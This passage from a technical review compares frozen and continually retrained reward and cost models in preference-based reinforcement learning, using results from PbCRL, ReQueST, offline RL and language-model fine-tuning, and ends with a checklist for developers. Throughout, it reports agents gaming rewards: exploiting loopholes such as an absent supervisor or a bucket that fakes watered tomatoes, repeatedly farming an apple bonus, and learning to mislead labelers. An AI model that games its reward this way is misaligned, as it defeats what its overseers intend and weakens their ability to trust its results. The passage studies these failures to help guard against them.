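*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* seems to contain the only direct comparison of frozen and retrained cost models. Its method, PbCRL, fits a cost model to labels collected in advance, then refits it on a small number of labels for trajectories from the current policy. In the experiment, 2,000 of the 20,000 labels came from this second stage. A frozen variant skipped the refitting. A synthetic labeler compared trajectories and marked each one as safe or unsafe.

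The table gives averages over five runs, along with agents trained on the true cost and on two cost models learned online throughout.

| Cost used in training | Goal: return | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Push: return | Push: true cost (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.5 | 20.7 | 4.8 | 36.2 |
| PbCRL, frozen | 24.8 | 22.7 | 3.8 | 37.5 |
| PbCRL, updated | 23.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 34.9 |
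| Standard Bradley-Terry model, online | 24.3 | 27.0 | 4.1 | 41.9 |
| RLSF, online | 5.8 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 20.1 |

Agents trained with a frozen cost model exceeded the cost limit by about 14% in Goal and 7% in Push, while those trained with an updated model stayed just below it. The Goal result is fairly convincing. The Push result is less so, because the gap of 2.6 between the two variants is smaller than the standard deviation of either, and even the agent trained on the true cost slightly exceeded the limit. Freezing made the agents somewhat less constrained in both tasks but did not cause the collapse seen in Road Runner.

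Two features of the experiment make its results hard to generalise. The online stage also recalibrated the model's safety margin, so the gain did not come only from new labels. The advance labels covered trajectories from an agent trained on the true cost, which developers would not normally have. A frozen model fitted only to an untrained agent's behaviour might do much worse.

The form of the cost model mattered more than whether it was frozen. The standard Bradley-Terry model was updated online but still ended with higher costs than frozen PbCRL. A model trained on comparisons learns to rank trajectories, but the cost limit applies to their average cost. Suppose five episodes have true costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, and the model predicts 0 for the first four and 40 for the last. It ranks them correctly, but its predicted average is 8 and the true average is 20, so the agent appears to meet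 a limit of 10.

PbCRL counters this by pushing its predictions for unsafe trajectories above a margin. Removing the margin from pretraining raised the true cost in Goal from 18.5 to 28.1, although the model's accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. In a harder task with a limit of 40, the standard model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's (82% against 80%), but the agent trained with it reached a cost of 50.8. Accuracy on labeled trajectories is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent will stay within the limit.

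RLSF, by contrast, was too cautious and gave up most of the return. The paper attributes this to labels on long segments, which make harmless states look unsafe. Chirra and colleagues had used labels on single steps in the goal and pushing tasks, and their agents were much less cautious.

In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) learned a cost model once from recorded trajectories and used it to train safer policies, but did not compare it with an updated version. They also kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which limits the distribution shift the cost model has to handle. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods that infer constraints from expert demonstrations often alternate between updating the policy and updating the constraint.

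## When a frozen reward model is enough

Collecting labels throughout training creates difficulties that a comparison of final scores does not show. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the complexity and expense of collecting preference data as a main challenge, and fresh labels on the current model's outputs are the hardest to collect. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for their labelers and paused training whenever the answers fell behind schedule. They found that collecting all labels in advance made training much simpler.

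Online labeling may also be dangerous, because it corrects an error only after the agent has acted on it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, trained a standard agent to collect apples on a platform without walls. Even in the best case, it fell off more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Falling that often is acceptable in a simulation but not with a real robot.

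People also have time to inspect a fixed reward model. What they learn about it still holds when the agent starts training, whereas some of it may no longer hold after each refit. Rahtz and colleagues steered through a simulated arena with a keyboard while a graph showed the predicted reward, so they could check whether it rose as they approached an apple.

The labels for the frozen model in the 2017 ablation covered only clumsy play and did not establish the value of winning a point. Nothing kept the agent near the behaviour in the labeled clips, either. Freezing has worked much better where developers removed at least one of these problems.

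### Covering the behaviour in advance

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, found a way to collect labels on behaviour that no agent has yet shown. Their method is called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization:

1. An agent explores the environment at random, without a labeler. A network learns from the recordings to predict what follows each action, and so becomes a simulator.
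2. The system searches this simulator for imaginary trajectories that would be useful to label.
3. The user marks each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system refits an ensemble of four reward networks. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the user is satisfied with what the model rates highly and poorly.
4. Developers freeze the reward model and deploy an agent that uses it, together with the simulator, to plan its actions.

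The search in step 2 looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is the probability that the learned simulator gives the trajectory, and λ sets how much realism counts. The system runs the search with four versions of J. They favour trajectories on which the reward networks disagree, trajectories with the highest predicted reward, trajectories with the lowest, and trajectories unlike any that the user has labeled.

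Searching for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward lets the user correct a reward model's errors before training, as online labeling does during training. The search finds behaviour that an agent exploiting the model would be drawn to, and the user can reject it before any agent tries it. In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. A few example trajectories showed that the goal lay up and to the right of the start, and the first reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was even better. The search therefore proposed points in the far corner, and the error disappeared after the user labeled them neutral.

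In that test, Reddy and colleagues started the agent in the lower left corner for training and in the upper right, next to the trap, for evaluation. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The main competing method was a form of online labeling, which collected labels on the behaviour of an agent trained on the current reward model. Such labels cover only the places the agent visits during training. Because that agent never went near the trap in training, its reward model detected no unsafe states, and it was caught in the trap 75% of the time in evaluation.

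The square was an easy case for ReQueST. A program did the labeling, each imaginary step could place the agent anywhere, and Reddy and colleagues describe the set-up partly as a sanity check. When the agents started their evaluation in the same corner where they had practised, ReQueST did no better than labeling real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. A car racing game was a harder test, since the agent saw only images and practised under the same conditions as in the evaluation. ReQueST still scored at least twice as high as its competitors. The low-reward trajectories contributed most in this game, because cars rarely leave the road in ordinary driving.

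### ReQueST with people in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues tried the method with human labelers in a 3D arena seen through the agent's eyes. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when it stepped on a switch. The simulator learned from 15,000 recordings of 20 contractors rather than from random exploration. Each contractor walked around the arena for eight hours, trying to avoid danger. Labelers then watched imaginary clips and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. They first labeled 500 random clips, then 200 that the system chose because their predicted reward was very high or very low.

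The recordings took 160 hours of human time, and the reward labels took only ten. The agent's performance levelled off after about 250 labeled clips, so more labels would not have helped.

On the platform without walls, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. All of ReQueST's falls were mistakes that contractors made while recording. Removing the recordings with falls and repeating the procedure did not noticeably change the agent's safety, so the simulator didn't need examples of falls. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three.

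In a second arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart and hardly touched the apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task, because its reward came from a frozen model that the blocks did not affect.

The agent also exploited near misses, as in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but in a different way. Rahtz and colleagues had added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the agent earned when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away and then looked back to collect the bonus again. Good coverage could not prevent this because the fault was in the bonus rule built on top of the reward model.

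ReQueST has four requirements that many tasks don't meet:

- **An accurate simulator.** In the 3D arena, imaginary apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours.
- **People who can explore safely.** Walking round an arena is easy to share among 20 contractors, but few people can fly a helicopter well enough to record every manoeuvre.
- **Danger that builds up visibly.** A walker approaches a cliff edge gradually, but a robot that holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe in an instant.
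- **Labelers who recognise danger.** They may miss forms of tampering more subtle than moving a red block.

Checking the reward model before deployment was also hard. Its error on labels kept out of training was a rather poor guide to the agent's performance, partly because the labeled clips did not always cover the states the agent later visited. Rahtz and colleagues eventually chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge that a developer could not do this if the real task were dangerous.

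### When early data settle the reward

Such wide coverage is unnecessary if the first data already determine the reward. Opryshko and colleagues tested this with a baseline called Freeze RM in four grid puzzles and three robot tasks, each with a loophole that raised the reward the agent observed but not the true reward. They fitted a reward model to observed rewards from data without the loophole. To collect this data, they removed the loophole from the puzzles and had the robots move randomly, which is very unlikely to trigger it. They then froze the model and trained the policy on its predictions, with ten runs per task.

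| Task | Loophole | Result with the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A button pays 5 points but moves the box the wrong way | Matched an agent trained on the true reward |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes worthless rocks pay more than diamonds | Matched |
| Reacher | Holding the arm in one small area pays 50 points | Matched |
| Half-Cheetah | Running fast with the front end low triggers a sensor fault that pays a bonus | Matched |
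| Ant | Running fast with heavy impacts triggers a similar fault | Matched on average, but one run failed badly |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is away | Collapsed |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato | Exploited |

Freezing the reward model protected these agents, because a model that kept learning from the observed rewards would have learned to reward the loopholes. Refitting therefore helps only if later feedback is at least as trustworthy as the earlier feedback, which is doubtful once an agent has learned to mislead its labelers.

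In Absent Supervisor, the supervisor was always present in the early data, so the reward model had no example of the shortcut being taken with the supervisor absent. The correct reward is the same whether or not the supervisor is there, but the frozen model failed to predict it. Nine of the ten agents ended up performing worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, the bucket changes what the agent observes, so a reward model that receives only those observations cannot distinguish real watering from the illusion.

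Some of the robot runs were also weak, even though the averages match. In both Ant and Half-Cheetah, three of the ten agents ended below the worst one trained on the true reward. In one bad Ant run, the predicted total reward rose far above anything the robot could earn while its real performance collapsed. A developer who trained only one agent would have had a fair chance of getting one of these weaker ones.

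These models were easier to train than a reward model that learns from preferences, because each step of their data came with a number, while a preference label gives only a single choice between two whole clips. Five successes out of seven is therefore probably an optimistic estimate for preference learning, even on tasks as simple as these.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a compromise between freezing and free updating. Before the agent learns from a surprising new experience, their method trains two trial copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower under the current reward and value estimates. This method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, including Absent Supervisor, though in Tomato Watering it needed a simulator that tracked the tomatoes' real state. On the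 robots, it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

### Keeping the policy near recorded behaviour

Developers can also accept that a reward model will be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour and discourage the agent from behaving in unfamiliar ways. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act during training, so there is no new behaviour to label.

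Most offline methods rely on pessimism. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they subtract from each estimated value a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. One common penalty shrinks with the number of times n that an action appears in the recordings:

$$\text{cautious value} = \text{estimated value} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With c = 2, an action with an estimated value of 5 that appears 100 times has a cautious value of 4.8. An action with an estimated value of 6 that appears only once has a cautious value of 4, so the agent chooses the first action. If the rare action really was better, caution has made the agent choose the worse one.

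Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, combined offline reinforcement learning with preference labels. Their system learns a reward model from comparisons between pairs of recorded clips, uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and trains a policy offline. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is offline training with the true reward, agents scored 94 in a small maze with 10 synthetic labels and 86 in a larger one with 15. From recordings of a robot moving between random points, the system also learned to circle a room anticlockwise by joining pieces of different recordings, although no recording contained a full circle.

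However, high scores on offline benchmarks can be misleading, because agents sometimes score well even with a useless reward. Shin and colleagues replaced the true reward with zero everywhere and trained again. On one set of Half-Cheetah recordings, the score fell only from 4,096 to 3,898. On one set of Hopper recordings, giving every step the same reward produced a better agent than the true reward, with 1,127 points against 1,046. A useless reward usually ruined the result only in tasks with random or very varied recordings, such as the mazes. A good score on the other tasks is almost no evidence of a frozen reward model's quality.

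Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an agent trained on recorded behaviour can do well even with a wrong reward. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent in effect maximises whatever reward it has while staying within the recorded behaviour in the long run. If everything it can do within that limit is good, it will do well with any reward. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid with lava to reach a key, and recordings that touched the lava stopped early. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about whatever follows the end of a recording, so it prefers the long recordings, which end near the key. It found the key with rewards that were zero, random or the exact opposite of the true ones.

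Offline training can therefore succeed if either the reward is right or the data is biased in the right direction. Recordings of a wider range of behaviour allow a better policy when the reward model is accurate, but they also give the agent more room to follow the model's mistakes. Labels should cover as much behaviour as possible, but the agent should be limited to behaviour for which the labels are reliable.

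Counting how often an action appears also misses uncertainty about its reward, because an action may appear thousands of times in the recordings without a single label that shows whether it is good. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by training several reward models and a value function for each. Where the value estimates disagree most, it lowers the discount factor so that uncertain future reward counts for less. For example, a next state with an estimated value of 50 contributes 49.5 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 37.5 with a factor of 0.75.

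With ten labels per task, Yang and colleagues reached an average score of 65 on ten robot arm tasks, compared with 30 for the method of Shin and colleagues. A separate test on seven tasks shows that such gains came even more from choosing which pairs to label than from pessimism about the reward. Using the lower discount with randomly chosen pairs raised the average from 46, the score of an earlier method, to 58. Choosing pairs on which the value functions disagreed raised it to 83, while choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed gave only 57.

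They also repeated the test with useless rewards. The table shows four of the seven tasks:

| Task | Reward learned from ten labels | Zero reward | Random reward | True reward negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a coffee cup | 59 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Sweeping | 79 | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| Pushing an object | 59 | 58 | 34 | 5 |
| Football | 45 | 33 | 41 | 44 |

In the first two tasks, the agent clearly succeeded because of the learned reward. In the football task, an agent trained on the opposite of the true reward did about as well as one trained on preferences, so that result is not evidence that the reward model helped.

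Rahtz and colleagues add a practical objection to offline training. Without a simulator, developers can find out how safe the finished agent is only by running it.

### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Language models have a similar safeguard. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on the reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, ρ is the starting model and π is the one in training. The second term costs the model something whenever it gives an answer that the starting model would have been less likely to give. It keeps answers varied and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In tasks where people judged only style, it also kept the text coherent.

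The penalty protects well against a reward model's error when the starting model rarely produces the answers it overrates, but poorly when those answers are already common. Under the best policy for this objective, an answer's share is proportional to its initial share times e^(r/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and the reward model overrates one kind of bad answer by 3, so that its weight rises by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. If one answer in a million was initially of this kind, the share stays below one in a thousand, but if one in a hundred was, it grows to 80%.

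Ziegler and colleagues also made an early comparison of online and offline labels for language models. They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and asked people to pick the best of four texts. In the offline version, all four texts came from the starting model. In the online version, people kept labeling texts from the current policy as it trained, providing three quarters of the labels in the first half of training, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times.

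For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, collecting all the labels before training (offline) worked about as well as collecting them during training (online). With 5,000 labels each, people preferred the online version 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description. Collecting 20,000 offline labels instead of 5,000 hardly helped. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data, because earlier work showed that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of labels.

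For summaries of internet posts, people preferred the online version 71% of the time, and the offline version often got facts wrong. Early labels were not enough, even with the penalty and a competent starting model.

That 71% reflects the preferences of labelers from the same company that had supplied the training labels. The online models had learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. People did not prefer these summaries to the first three sentences of the text. Online labeling had brought the model closer to what the labelers chose, including any choices made with this shortcut.

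Later work on language models has mostly confirmed that fresh labels help, though unevenly. *LIONs* (2024) first trained a model on 10,000 existing comparisons, then compared two ways of adding more. Adding 10,000 comparisons of the model's own new answers improved chat quality about as much as expanding the existing set to 100,000. The fresh comparisons helped little on tests of knowledge and core skills. The experiment trained the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so it shows the value of fresh data but doesn't measure the harm of a frozen reward model.

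The penalty can also make a policy's answers worse by holding the policy too close to mediocre recorded answers, according to *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which trains a model to answer customer reviews. The paper loosens the constraint but still keeps the policy within the range of the data.

Sometimes no penalty strength makes the intended behaviour score highest. Suppose a safe starting policy earns an observed reward of 10. The intended behaviour earns 14 at a distance of 4 from the starting policy, and a loophole earns 30 at a distance of 6. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the intended behaviour beats the starting policy only if λ is below 1 (14 − 4λ > 10), and it beats the loophole only if λ is above 8 (14 − 4λ > 30 − 6λ). Opryshko and colleagues looked for a workable strength in their four grid puzzles. None existed in any of the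 ten runs of Rocks and Diamonds, but one existed in 40 to 100% of the Absent Supervisor runs, depending on how they measured distance and derived the policies.

### Deciding whether to freeze

The following checks start with the cheapest. A developer can stop at the first one that clearly succeeds.

1. **Does good behaviour lie close to the data?** Look through the recordings, or samples from the starting policy, for competent behaviour or pieces that would add up to it. If it is there, add pessimism or a penalty, and use the check of Luo and colleagues to find failures that are likely to spread despite the penalty. For offline training, also train agents on zero, random and negated rewards. If they do as well as the agent trained on the learned reward, freezing is harmless for this task, but the reward model remains untested for any other.
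2. **Do the early labels settle the reward?** Fit two reward models to separate halves of the labels, and let both rank clips of much better behaviour, from demonstrations or a short trial run. Then collect about 100 new labels on those clips. If the models agree with each other and with the new labels, freezing is reasonable. During training, compare the agent's predicted reward with that of an expert demonstration. If the agent's is far higher, someone should look at the clips.
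3. **Can people label the important behaviour before the agent acts?** This requires a simulator, built or learned, and labelers who recognise bad outcomes. Search for trajectories with the highest predicted reward, label them, refit the model, and repeat until new searches no longer turn up behaviour that people reject. Search for the lowest predicted reward as well if the task is dangerous.

A frozen reward model that passes the checks may no longer be enough with a new agent, a stronger training algorithm or a much longer run, so the checks need repeating after any such change.

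If every check fails and the agent can run safely, developers should keep labelling its current behaviour until training ends. If they can't afford that, they should save part of the labelling budget for later in the run and stop training when people no longer prefer the newer policies to the older ones. If running the agent is dangerous, they should train it in a simulator or use a tested system to block dangerous actions. Where neither is possible, imitating the best recorded behaviour is safer than optimising a reward model that nobody can check.
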